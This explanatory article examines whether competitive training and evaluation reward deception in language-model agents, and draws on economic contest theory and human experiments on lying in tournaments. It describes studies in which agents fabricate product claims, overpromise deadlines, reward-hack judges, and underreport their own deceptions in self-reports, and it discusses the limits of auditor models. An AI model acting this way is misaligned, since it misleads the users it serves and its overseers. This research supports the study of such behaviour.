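# Do competitive training and evaluation setups reward deception in language model agents?

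## Competition, deception and reward: the concepts needed

A language model is a program that produces text, and developers shape that text by rewarding some outputs over others. Often the reward is competitive, meaning that it depends on whether one answer beats another, one agent (a language model that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by selling or negotiating) beats another, or a new version of a model beats the old one on a test. People sometimes win competitions by deceiving, and researchers have begun to measure whether models come to do the same.

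In a competitive training setup, two sales agents might each write a short pitch for the same protective case for a sports watch. A customer reads both and picks one, and the developer trains the model on the chosen pitch and discards the other. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran this procedure with simulated customers and used a single model to write both pitches, instructing it to stay true to the product description. Nobody asks for a false claim, but if false claims help a pitch get picked, they accumulate in the training data, and the next version of the model learns from them.

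### Lies and deception

A lie is a statement that the speaker's own information contradicts. The traditional philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires that the speaker believe the statement to be false and intend the hearer to believe it. Whether a language model believes or intends anything is an open question, so the first definition is easier to apply, since it requires only a record of what information the model had. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) created such a record in *Evolving Deception* by giving bidding agents private profiles. One profile describes a junior web developer who needs at least 21 days for a job that the client wants in 14, so a bidder with that profile lies if it promises delivery in 14 days.

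Deception means causing another party to hold a false belief in order to gain from it. A lie deceives only if someone believes it. A speaker can also deceive without lying, by keeping quiet or by saying something true but misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", a present-tense statement that invited listeners to conclude there had never been one.

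The watch example shows how hard the boundary can be to draw. Before training, the model's pitch did not mention the material. One trained version mentioned "high-quality materials", which is too vague to be false but may raise a buyer's expectations. Another advertised soft and flexible silicone, although there was no silicone in the product description. El and Zou count this as clear misrepresentation. Strictly, it is a fabrication and not a lie, because the description does not give the material and so does not contradict the claim, which might even be true. Philosophers discuss a close parallel in which a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe convinces a woman that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On Thomas Carson's definition he has deceived her, since the claim was false and he did not believe it.

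The words "in order to gain" raise the question of whether deception requires intent, and researchers disagree. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count outputs as deceptive if they systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whether they are a by-product of training or the model selected them to advance a goal. This difference matters little for the question of what training rewards. A customer who picks the silicone pitch rewards the claim whether the model planned it or stumbled on it, and "in order to gain" can be read as meaning that the behaviour persists because it was rewarded. Intent matters more for predicting what happens outside training. Shi and colleagues expect by-product deception to stay within the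 range of situations that the training data covered, and deception that serves a goal to be limited only by the model's capabilities.

### Ways of paying contestants

A piece rate pays an agent only for its own output. For example, the agent might earn a commission on every watch case it sells, regardless of what others sell. A tournament pays according to rank, and a winner-take-all tournament pays only the contestant who comes first. Two bidders for one contract are in a winner-take-all tournament. They are also in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. (Their payoffs add up to the value of the contract rather than to zero, but subtracting a constant doesn't change either bidder's best strategy.) The client's payoff is not part of that sum. If both bidders exaggerate, the client is harmed even though one of the bidders still wins the contract.

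A relative reward is the counterpart in training: a signal that scores an output by comparison with other outputs.

A seller on commission can profit from lying even without a rival, so finding lies in a competition does not establish that the competition caused them. Switching from a piece rate to winner-take-all tends to change several things at once. The seller now has a rival to beat, much more may depend on a single claim, and someone has a motive to expose the claim if it is false. Each of these changes could affect the rate of lying, and not necessarily in the same direction.

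### How a reward changes what a model does

Reward affects a model most directly by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks answers, or a second model that predicts what people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real objective. This makes reward hacking possible, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. When the reward comes from a judge (the person or model that decides who wins), one way to hack it is to convince the judge of something false.

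Fine-tuning on winning outputs is simpler. The developer samples several outputs, keeps the best-scoring one and trains the model to imitate it. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, while El and Zou used two. Because the model imitates the whole winning text, if a pitch won because of its opening line but also named a made-up material, the model learns both.

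A little arithmetic shows how this selection works. Suppose the model bluffs in a share p of its pitches, and a bluffing pitch beats an honest one with probability w. Among the winners of random pairs, the share that bluff is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

With invented values of 10% for p and 60% for w, bluffs make up 11.8% of the winners. If the retrained model reproduces the winners' mix exactly and the developer keeps repeating the procedure, the share of bluffs passes one half in the twelfth round. If customers see through bluffs often enough to push w below one half, the same procedure makes bluffing less common. If p is zero, bluffing stays at zero, because selection can only amplify what the model already does some of the time.

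A reward can also change an agent's behaviour through written instructions, without changing its weights. In the set-up of Ying and colleagues, an agent finishes a round of bidding, reads the record and the result, writes down why it won or lost, and then rewrites its strategy for the next round. The neutral version of the prompt lets the agent adjust its approach freely and doesn't mention honesty. A lesson such as "always commit to the client's deadline" would shape the next bid. A developer can read and delete such a lesson much more easily than a change in the weights, but the lesson can affect the agent's behaviour after a single round.

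An evaluation that changes neither a model's weights nor its instructions can still reward deception, but only if somebody uses the score to make a decision. Otherwise it may reveal deception without rewarding it. Lambert describes how AI companies "hillclimb" on evaluations, meaning that they make a model incrementally better at a chosen set of tests and use the scores to compare training runs. They also serve two models to users and see which one people prefer. If the version that bluffs scores higher, the company keeps it. Best-of-N sampling works in a similar way on a smaller scale. The system generates N answers and shows the user only the one with the top score. Choosing one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information, while a training run can draw on feedback about many thousands of outputs. But selection can still favor a deceptive model without anyone noticing the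 deception.

### Comparison among samples and contests with a rival

Relative rewards are common in ordinary training, so a phrase like "competitive training" covers some procedures that involve no competitor at all. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred; *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as a classification problem on preference data. Group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward R with the average of the group:

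advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

*COPO* (2025) explains that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and answers with below-average rewards become less likely. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) discusses.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one, as in a tournament where the margin of victory doesn't affect the prize. If the two answers in a group receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards were 1 and 0. This matters for deception because a slight embellishment that raises the score only a little can produce as large an update as a much bigger improvement.

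Still, there is no opponent here, because all the answers come from the same weights and none is written in response to another. When a fixed scorer rates each answer separately, the comparison mostly shifts the zero point, so an answer that would earn more under a piece rate also earns more under the relative reward. In El and Zou's experiment, customers read both pitches side by side, so the success of one does depend on what the other offers. But the losing side gets no chance to reply, and the agent's instructions do not mention a competitor.

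In some setups, the opponent can respond to a lie. Ying and colleagues told their agents that they were competing, and in the longer version of the task each bidder could question the other's claims before the client decided. A rival might challenge the promise of 14 days. But it cannot see the private profile, so it has to look for inconsistencies in what the other bidder has said, and it may answer with a lie of its own instead. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning agents affect one another's rewards. In self-play, which is one form of this, a model trains against copies of itself. A lie that worked early in training may stop working once the opponent has adapted to it. In debate, two models argue before a judge that is usually weaker than they are, and the method relies on each model's incentive to expose the other's falsehoods.

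### How researchers detect deception

The most straightforward method is to compare a statement with facts the researchers already know. In a designed experiment, they wrote those facts themselves, such as the figure of 21 days in the bidder's profile. This method catches fabrications. Its main weakness is that it does badly on true statements that mislead and on omissions, where someone has to decide what the speaker ought to have mentioned. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for models) and found that all of them tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on misleading truths. If competition pushes models from outright lies towards careful half-truths, the models would appear more honest on most existing tests.

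Because experiments generate thousands of messages, researchers usually have a second model, the auditor, make the comparison. Ying and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each bidder's profile and statement and had it list every discrepancy. They then compared its judgments in 50 sessions with those of two human experts. The auditor agreed well with the humans on whether a given turn was deceptive, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But GPT-4o also played the client who chose the winner, so the auditor may miss the same subtle distortions that win over the client.

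An auditor also measures only what its prompt specifies. El and Zou tested for disinformation by asking GPT-4o whether a message introduced numbers that were absent from the source text. That rule would count an accurate figure from elsewhere as disinformation and miss a false claim with no numbers. El and Zou validated each auditing prompt on ten positive and ten negative examples, far too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. The auditor flagged only about 1 to 3% of the sales pitches in the main experiment, so false alarms could make up a good part of those flags.

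Neither method can distinguish a deliberate lie from a mistake. To tell them apart, researchers look for a plan to mislead in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But the written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Shi and colleagues treat such unfaithful reasoning as itself a form of deception, which can arise simply because training rewarded plausible-sounding explanations.

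Asking the model afterwards has a similar problem. Ying and colleagues had agents assess their own statements, and these self-reports were least reliable when the agents had been advised to deceive. Agents that had revised their strategies freely, or under advice to be honest, acknowledged every deception the auditor had found. After advice to win by deceiving, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged only 67% of its deceptions and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 70%.

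## How a prize changes the return on a lie

A web developer who needs 21 days for a job might promise to finish it in 14. The lie benefits the developer only if it wins a contract they would otherwise have lost. It is therefore worth more when the contract pays more or when the promise raises the developer's chance of winning by more. In a contest, unlike a commission, that increase depends partly on what the other bidders promise.

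### The condition for lying

Suppose that winning pays Δ more than losing, and that a false report raises the chance of winning by g. The product Δ × g is the return on the lie: the expected gain from a false report over a true one. Two costs count against it. The lying cost c is what the speaker gives up by lying for reasons other than payoff, such as guilt in a person or the effect of honesty training in a model. The expected penalty is the chance d that someone catches the lie, multiplied by the resulting loss F, which includes any prize the liar would otherwise have kept. The agent lies when

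Δ × g > c + d × F

If the contract is worth $1,000 and promising 14 days raises the developer's chance of getting it from 30% to 50%, the return is $200. The developer lies unless guilt and the expected penalty together outweigh that.

This calculation applies even if the language model never does it. During training, the return on a lie is the average extra reward for producing false text, and training makes false text more common when that extra reward outweighs any pressure against it.

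In a tournament, unlike under a piece rate, the return on a lie depends on what others report. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) paid people $1 for every number puzzle they reported solving or, in a two-person tournament, $2 per puzzle if they reported more than their partner and nothing otherwise. For someone who solved 8 puzzles, reporting 12 earns an extra $4 under the piece rate. In the tournament, the same lie earns an extra $24 if the partner reports 10, because an honest report would have earned nothing. It earns an extra $8 if the partner reports 7, and nothing if the partner reports 15. Faravelli and colleagues add that honest work loses value once someone decides to inflate their score, and loses more if they expect their partner to do the same.

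### A contest with two possible reports

A simpler contest shows how the number of rivals and their honesty affect the return. Each of n contestants privately sees a result, HIGH or LOW, and reports either HIGH or LOW. The best report wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each rival reports HIGH with probability q, truthfully or not. If a third of contestants have HIGH results, a q of 0.5 means that a quarter of those with LOW results lie, and a q of 0.9 means that 85% of them do.

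A contestant who reports HIGH ties with every rival who did the same, and wins with an average probability of [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / (nq). A LOW report can win only if all the rivals also report LOW, and even then it wins the draw only one time in n. The gain from reporting HIGH is the difference:

g = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / (nq) − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ / n

This simplifies to [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹] / (nq). To express it in money, suppose the organiser budgets a fixed average wage W per contestant and gives the whole pot, n × W, to the winner.

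| Contestants | Chance that each rival reports HIGH | Chance of winning with HIGH | Chance of winning with LOW | Gain | Return on a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 W |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 W |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 4.1 W |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.9 W |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.19 | almost 0 | 0.19 | 1.1 W |

With two contestants, the gain from a lie is one half whatever the rival does. *Lying in competitive environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2024) used this property to hold the financial incentive constant in a lottery experiment. With six contestants and a larger pot, the return nearly doubles when half the rivals report HIGH. It falls back to 1.1 W when nearly all of them do, because a HIGH report then gives little more than a one-in-six chance of winning. So concentrating the prize raises the return on a lie, and widespread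 lying by rivals lowers it. But the return never drops below W, and a contestant who honestly reports LOW against five rivals who nearly always report HIGH has almost no chance of winning.

The effect of adding contestants depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the prize stays the same when four more contestants join, the return on a lie rises only when HIGH reports are rare (below about 26%) and falls when they are common.

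The comparison with a piece rate also depends on the budget. A piece rate that pays W for a HIGH report and nothing for a LOW one makes a lie worth W, but it costs the organiser less than the tournament does. If half the contestants report HIGH, the organiser could spend as much as in the tournament by paying 2W per HIGH report. A lie would then be worth 2W, slightly more than in the six-way tournament. On payoffs alone, tournaments aren't inherently worse for honesty, because the incentive to lie depends on how much money is tied to a single claim.

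People may also care about winning for its own sake. In the two-player model of Dato and colleagues, a contestant with a LOW result lies if

c < (1 − φ)(Δ + D) / 2

Here D is the desire to win, the value placed on beating a rival beyond the prize, and φ is the weight the contestant gives to the rival's payoff. Without a rival, the condition for lying in the same lottery is c < Δ / 2. A rival adds the desire to win, but also means that the liar takes the prize from somebody. The contest makes lying more attractive only if φ is below D / (D + Δ). For example, if beating the rival is worth a quarter of the prize gap, anyone who values the rival's dollar at more than 20 cents is less willing to lie in the contest than alone.

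### Audits and penalties

Disqualifying liars is a weak deterrent in a large contest. Suppose that all n contestants have a LOW result, a contestant's rivals all report honestly, and the only drawback of lying is the risk of disqualification. An honest contestant wins with probability 1/n. A liar wins unless an audit catches the lie, so disqualification deters lying only if audits catch at least 1 − 1/n of lies. That threshold is 50% with two contestants, 83% with six and 99% with a hundred.

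*Contests With Doping* (Ryvkin, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about sport: under fairly general conditions, preventing doping takes more frequent random tests as the number of contestants grows. Even a small penalty on top of expulsion makes testing more effective, especially in large contests. In the lottery, a fine of a tenth of the prize cuts the required detection rate from 99% to 90% with a hundred contestants, but only from 50% to about 45% with two. Fine-tuning on winning outputs has no equivalent of the fine. If the developer catches a lie in a pitch and discards it, the model learns nothing from that pitch. Reinforcement learning can give the lie a negative reward.

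Deterrence also depends on how rivals behave. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) models two teams that split a prize according to their effort, where cheating makes effort more effective. The paper focuses on managers who push contestants to cheat, but its formulas also cover a contestant acting alone. If cheating doubles the effect of effort, it is worth about 19% of the prize against a clean rival and 14% against a cheating one, after the cost of effort. With a fine of half the prize, both contestants cheat if audits catch fewer than about 28% of cheats, and neither does if audits catch more than 39%. Between those rates, cheating is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to stay clean.

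When returns depend on what others do, the same rules can also support more than one stable outcome. Curry and Mongrain, in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, find that organisers can reduce this problem by giving first prize to whoever performed best without cheating. This also reduces the monitoring needed. One reason is that, in the lottery, an honest LOW report that would have lost to a liar now wins whenever the audit catches the lie, which raises the return on honesty. Checking the winner more than the loser reduces monitoring further, as does giving non-winners a prize, which narrows the gap Δ.

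Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments*, show that the leader has more incentive to cheat than the trailing contestant when audits are unlikely, and less when they are likely. They also find that correlated audits, which check all the contestants or none, deter cheating better than independent ones.

### Talk that nobody can check

In the lottery, the prize automatically goes to the best report, but a client who chooses between bidders can, and sometimes should, ignore what they say.

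*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. No message carries a direct penalty for the sender, and the receiver can't check the message but understands the sender's motives. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the most informative equilibrium is better for the receiver when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

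Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller wants the buyer to overestimate it by 0.1. The formulas in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, imply that the seller can credibly convey only whether quality is above or below 0.3. A seller with quality of exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from the average quality in the lower range (0.15) and in the upper range (0.65). If the seller wants an overestimate of 0.25 or more, nothing the seller says is informative.

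Wolitzky explains that when the interests of sender and receiver are fully opposed, every equilibrium gives each side the same payoff it would get from meaningless babble. Talk is also uninformative if the sender wants a yes regardless of the facts, as a bidder does. If promising 14 days made a client more likely to hire, every bidder would promise 14 days, and a client who realised this would disregard the promise. The gain g would then be zero, and even a tiny disincentive to lie would keep a bidder honest.

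There are exceptions. A seller who earns the same from either of two goods can credibly tell a buyer which is better, and in one of Wolitzky's examples this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. It is unclear how robust this is, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could lead the seller to recommend it regardless of which is better. A receiver can also get the truth from two senders who both know it by responding to any disagreement with an action that hurts both. A judge who has to name a winner can't do that, because whatever hurts one contestant helps the other.

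Human receivers seem to discount inflated claims. In *Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018), senders made a nonbinding promise of part of $10 to a receiver, who then decided whether to play. In the first laboratory round, the average promise was $4.80 from a lone sender and $5.60 when two senders competed. Receivers neither expected nor got significantly more money under competition. A promise of $6 with competition meant about the same as a promise of $5 without it. Counting every broken promise as deception would therefore have overstated how many people were misled.

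### A judge that takes claims at face value

These results hold only if the receiver takes the speaker's motives into account. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) opens with the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and considers games in which some players may reason less carefully. Lies can then work even when telling them doesn't itself lower the speaker's payoff, and in some of the main cases the rational players exploit the less rational ones without falling for lies themselves.

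Suppose the lottery has such a judge, who believes the reports with probability t and otherwise picks a winner at random. The gain from lying becomes t × g, which is zero if the judge never believes the reports and positive otherwise. In a two-player contest for $1,000, a lie is worth $100 if the judge believes the reports a fifth of the time.

A trained judge can be knowledgeable and still naive in this sense. The receiver in the theory knows how senders choose their messages and adjusts when they change. But if a developer fixes the judge's weights and then trains contestants against it, the judge will trust a 14-day promise as much as before, even as a growing share of the bidders who make it can't keep it. The judge may never learn to discount such promises as the human receivers did, so lying stays profitable.

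Retraining the judge helps if the new data include what happened afterwards, such as actual delivery dates. If the data record only which pitch customers preferred, the judge learns to predict what customers will believe, including false claims.

### Claims that a rival can disprove

A rival can make up for some of the judge's naivety when there is evidence to show. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. For example, contractors might choose whether to show a client their past delivery records. A shrewd client who knows that the records exist may not need competition between contractors, because she treats silence as a bad sign. The contractor with the best record shows it, the next best then shows theirs to avoid being grouped with the worst, and so on.

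Competition is not generally enough when the client is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the client then needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill. Gentzkow and Kamenica state that the condition for full disclosure in this model is that at least one party wants the facts known, whatever they are.

Two bidders for one contract usually meet that condition for facts about each other, but they don't meet it for facts that hurt both, since neither gains from telling the client that the job isn't worth doing. The rival also needs access to the evidence, which the bidders in Ying and colleagues' study lacked. Debate protocols likewise depend on whether a model can point to something the judge can check.

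*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes pure talk and proof as the two extremes of a continuum, and much of what a sales agent says falls between them. For example, a buyer can find out whether a watch case is silicone, but only after buying the watch. A competing seller has a reason to find out before the sale and tell the buyer.

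## Lying in human tournaments: what the experiments found and why

In most experiments on lying in tournaments, participants report their own results, the highest report wins, and neither a judge nor a rival can expose a false claim. These experiments therefore give some evidence of how people respond to a rival and to a larger reward for lying, but very little of how they respond to the risk of getting caught.

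### Tournaments against piece rates

Faravelli and colleagues used number puzzles to identify liars without participants expecting it. They gave 119 students at the University of Queensland five minutes for 20 grids of numbers, each to be searched for two numbers that added up to 10. The students put their worksheets in a box that stayed closed until they had left, then wrote on a separate slip how many puzzles they wanted to claim. Each student's worksheet and slip had the same ID number, so the researchers could compare them later.

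Every student worked once under the piece rate and once in the winner-take-all tournament. Across both orders, 45% overstated how many puzzles they had solved under the piece rate, and 63% did so in the tournament. The difference was larger in students' first tasks, at 36% under the piece rate and 68% in the tournament. In those first tasks, the average overstatement was 1.4 puzzles under the piece rate and 5.4 in the tournament. Some students may have miscounted by one. When Faravelli and colleagues reclassified the probable miscounts, the shares fell to 29% and 55%.

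The first task gives the cleaner comparison because lying carried over from one task to the next. Among students who did the tournament first, 55% lied under the piece rate, compared with 36% of those who started with the piece rate.

Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007), in *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, found a much weaker effect among 65 students in Barcelona. The students solved computer mazes for 30 minutes and kept their own tally, while a hidden program took a screenshot at every mouse click. The piece rate was €0.30 per maze. In the tournament, only the best of six contestants was paid for the mazes, at €1.80 each. Reporting 25 mazes therefore earned €7.50 under the piece rate and €45 for a tournament winner. Students could cheat by inflating the tally, switching to an easier level, or using two built-in aids that the instructions prohibited.

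Under the piece rate, 37.5% of students cheated in some way, compared with 42.4% in the tournament. If the pay scheme had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 68.5% of the time (p = 0.685). But with so few students, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 29, so it doesn't contradict the 18-point rise in the Queensland experiment.

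The tournament did seem to increase cheating among students who were bad at mazes. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer split the group at the median of 27 solved mazes and found that the weaker half cheated more in the tournament, while the stronger half did not. The evidence is thin, with roughly 16 people in each cell and a one-sided test that only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Ability also accounts for an apparent sex difference. The share of women who cheated rose from 29% to 60% in the tournament, with no such rise among men. But the women had solved fewer mazes on average, and the difference between the sexes was no longer significant once the analysis allowed the effect of competition to vary with ability.

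Weak players may have cheated to save face or to keep some chance of winning. Their behavior differs from Stowe and Gilpatric's model, in which the leader has more incentive to cheat than a trailing contestant when audits are unlikely. But the students in Barcelona didn't know who was ahead, whereas the leader in the model does.

Belot and Schröder (2013), in *Sloppy work, lies and theft*, asked people to identify euro coins and report their output. In the competitive version, according to Dato and colleagues, the best of four contestants won €50 and the other three got nothing. People lied significantly more often in this version than under a piece rate, and they also worked harder. Tournaments in which people can lie do not always increase effort, however. The Barcelona students solved about the same number of mazes under both schemes, and in their first task the Queensland students solved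 an average of 4.2 puzzles under the piece rate but 2.7 in the tournament.

All three comparisons vary the pay as well as the competition. Dato and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the results differ. When only one contestant in six gets paid, a lie may seem unlikely to change who wins, whereas the coin contest had fewer contestants and a large prize. They also cite research in which lying increased with the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay.

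### When only one contestant can lie

People might lie in a tournament because they want the prize, or because they expect their rival to lie and don't want to lose unfairly. In *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021) tried to separate these motives by taking away the rival's ability to lie.

The 356 participants, mostly students in Lyon, rolled a die 24 times in private and reported the results. The die had three equally likely colours, worth 0, 1 and 2 points, so an honest person would average 1 point per roll. Under the piece rate, each point paid €0.18. In the two-person tournament, each point paid the winner €0.36 and the loser nothing. In a third version, one contestant rolled and reported as before, while the other watched a video of a die roll and a computer recorded the result. Both contestants knew this.

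Some participants saw their counterpart's reports after every roll, and others only at the end:

| Pay scheme | Average report, feedback at the end | Average report, feedback after every roll |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Tournament, both can lie | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Tournament, one can lie | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Reports were significantly higher in the ordinary tournament than under either of the other schemes (p < 0.001). The one-sided tournament did not differ significantly from the piece rate (p = 0.282). When participants received feedback only at the end, 27% of those in the ordinary tournament claimed the maximum on all 24 rolls, compared with 5% under the piece rate.

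Benistant and colleagues conclude that people lie more in tournaments mostly because they fear losing a contest that may be unfair. But the third version also changed the score needed to win. An honest rival averages 24 points over 24 rolls, and a player who claims 32, about the average for the one-sided tournament, beats that rival roughly 97% of the time. Claiming more adds almost nothing to the chance of winning. A claim of 32 would probably lose to a rival who also lies, who may claim 37 or more.

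Money can't be the whole explanation either. A contestant who was almost certain to win still earned €0.36 for each further point, twice the piece rate, yet people in the one-sided tournament did not lie significantly more than people on the piece rate. Dato and colleagues describe a 2019 contest in which the gain from a lie was the same whether or not the first player was able to lie. The second players lied about equally often in both cases. This suggests that the possibility of a dishonest rival has little effect when it doesn't change what a person needs to claim to win.

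Beliefs about other people still seem to matter. Under the piece rate, participants lied more when they saw their counterpart's reports after every roll (p = 0.035), although those reports didn't affect their own pay. In the tournaments, seeing the reports made no significant difference. Benistant and colleagues suspected that people in tournaments already expected others to lie, and tested this with 102 new participants who guessed other people's reports before each roll. Before seeing any reports, those on the piece rate underestimated the average by 13%, and those in the tournament by only 3%. In this follow-up, however, reports were not significantly higher in the tournament than under the piece rate (1.55 against 1.46). Guessing what others would report may have made the piece-rate group compete as well.

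### Who enters a tournament, and who wins it

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided who competed. Outside the laboratory, people often choose competitive jobs, so widespread lying in a field could result from the people it attracts as well as from the pressure it puts on them.

In the last part of their experiment, Faravelli and colleagues let the students choose between the piece rate and the tournament. Of those who had lied under both schemes, 40% chose the tournament, compared with 24% of those who had never lied. The reasons students gave fit this pattern. Of those who mentioned planning to cheat, 80% chose the tournament, while nobody who mentioned expecting others to be dishonest chose it.

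These percentages come from small groups, about 17 of 43 habitual liars and 8 of 33 honest students, and a simple comparison of the two would not rule out chance. The paper's regressions show a statistically significant link between earlier lying and entry. But their margins of error are based on differences between sessions, and with only about four sessions, such margins are often too narrow.

*Don't hate the player, hate the game* (Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin, 2016) found that participants who lied more when there was no competition were no more likely to choose to compete later. Participants first did a timed maths task and learned only afterwards that their pay would depend on their own report, which let the researchers measure both ability and willingness to lie. Some participants then chose between a piece rate and a two-person contest, while others had to compete. Those with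 a choice were more likely to enter the contest if they thought themselves relatively able, and less likely if they expected others to lie.

Dutcher and colleagues suggest one reason for the disagreement. Half of the Queensland puzzles had no solution, and students who had wasted time on them might have felt entitled to claim a few extra, so some of the lying may have come from grievance. The maths task has a different limitation. People lied so little under the piece rate that it is hard to identify those generally inclined to lie and see which pay scheme they chose.

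In both experiments, contests increased lying among people who hadn't chosen them. In the maths task, people the researchers assigned to the contest lied even more than those who had chosen it. About 27% of the Queensland students lied in the tournament but not under the piece rate, and in their choice of pay scheme they resembled the honest students more than the habitual liars. An organisation that screened out habitual liars could therefore still have people who lie when they compete.

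Tournaments are supposed to select the best performers, but the possibility of lying also weakens this selection. Dutcher and colleagues found no difference in ability between people who chose the tournament and people who chose the piece rate. Some weak performers entered because they expected little lying from others, and they apparently intended to lie more themselves. Some strong performers stayed out because they expected a lot of lying.

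Even so, the results of a contest full of dishonest reports can reflect quality to some extent. In *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) had groups of five think up alternative uses for a piece of paper and then score their own ideas and one another's. The person with the highest total won the only prize. People did cheat, but each step up in an objective ranking of quality raised the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points. If everyone had cared only about winning, they would all have given themselves the highest score and their rivals the lowest, and quality would have had no effect on the result.

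Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of being seen as cheats. The contestants had read one another's ideas, so they could tell when someone with poor ideas had won, even though individual scores stayed secret. A contestant with good ideas could win without looking suspicious. In their model, people's reluctance to lie depends on what others will think of them, and it weakens when quality is hard to judge, because others then give a surprising winner the benefit of the doubt.

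### After a win or a loss

Many competitions repeat, so the result of one round could affect how honest people are in the next. Researchers disagree about whether winners or losers become less honest.

In *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, Necker and Paetzel (2022) ran two rounds of the number-puzzle contest with 379 people in Hamburg. The winner of each pair received €7.50 and the loser €2.50. In the first round, eventual winners overstated their scores by about 3 puzzles and eventual losers by about 1. In the second round, the first-round losers increased their overstatements to more than 2.5 puzzles on average, while the first-round winners reduced theirs slightly, to about 2.5. Whether people faced a random opponent or someone with the same first-round result made no significant difference.

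Part of this convergence could be a statistical artefact. Overstating helped people win the first round, so many winners had just told an unusually big lie and would tend to tell a smaller one next time even if winning had no effect on them. For the same reason, losers would tend to tell bigger lies the next time. This can't explain why the whole group's average overstatement rose from about 2.1 puzzles to 2.6, although people might also have lied more because no one was punished the first time. Necker and Paetzel checked for the artefact and conclude that losing does increase cheating. They suggest that people have a goal, such as a certain income, and that losers cheat to reach it while winners have less need to.

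Necker and Paetzel compare their results with two earlier experiments. Charness and colleagues (2014) ran ten rounds of a ranked task in which participants could pay to inflate their own output, and winners did so less often than lower-ranked participants. The comparison is imperfect because participants also learned after every round how much others had cheated. Schurr and Ritov (2016) reported the opposite. Winners of a competition cheated more in a later, unrelated task, which the researchers attributed to a sense of entitlement.

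The two findings might be compatible if losers cheat to win the next round and winners feel free to cheat elsewhere. But *Does competition make us less moral?* (Isler, 2023) describes an experiment by Isler's team that also used a separate honesty game after the competition, and there the losers of a number-guessing contest became more dishonest while the winners did not change. Isler's team found this in an exploratory analysis, and nobody had replicated it when he wrote. Overall, the evidence leans towards losers cheating more, though it comes from quite different tasks.

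Competing may also affect honesty towards people who had no part in the competition. *The indirect effect of monetary incentives on deception* reports a laboratory study in which people worked under one of several pay schemes and then played an unrelated game where they could profit by sending someone a deceptive message. Those who had worked in a tournament were less honest than those paid a piece rate, but only if they didn't know how their performance compared with others'. Among people who did know, honesty was lowest when the difference in performance was small, whatever the pay scheme.

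### Holding the money constant

Dato and colleagues designed their lottery experiment so that a lie was worth the same with and without a rival. They also wanted to separate the desire to win from concern for the person who loses the prize.

They recruited participants in Britain and the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result. A roll of one to four counted as LOW, and a five or six as HIGH. Everyone could receive either £1.20 or £0.20, and in every condition, reporting HIGH instead of LOW raised the chance of the larger amount by exactly 50 percentage points. The conditions differed in who else was involved:

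- In the contest, two participants reported, the one with the better report received £1.20, and the other received £0.20. A random draw settled ties.
- In the individual condition, a random draw took the place of the rival. With a probability of 45%, the computer treated the participant as if a rival had reported LOW, and with a probability of 55% as if a rival had reported HIGH, which matched the reports in a first session of the contest.
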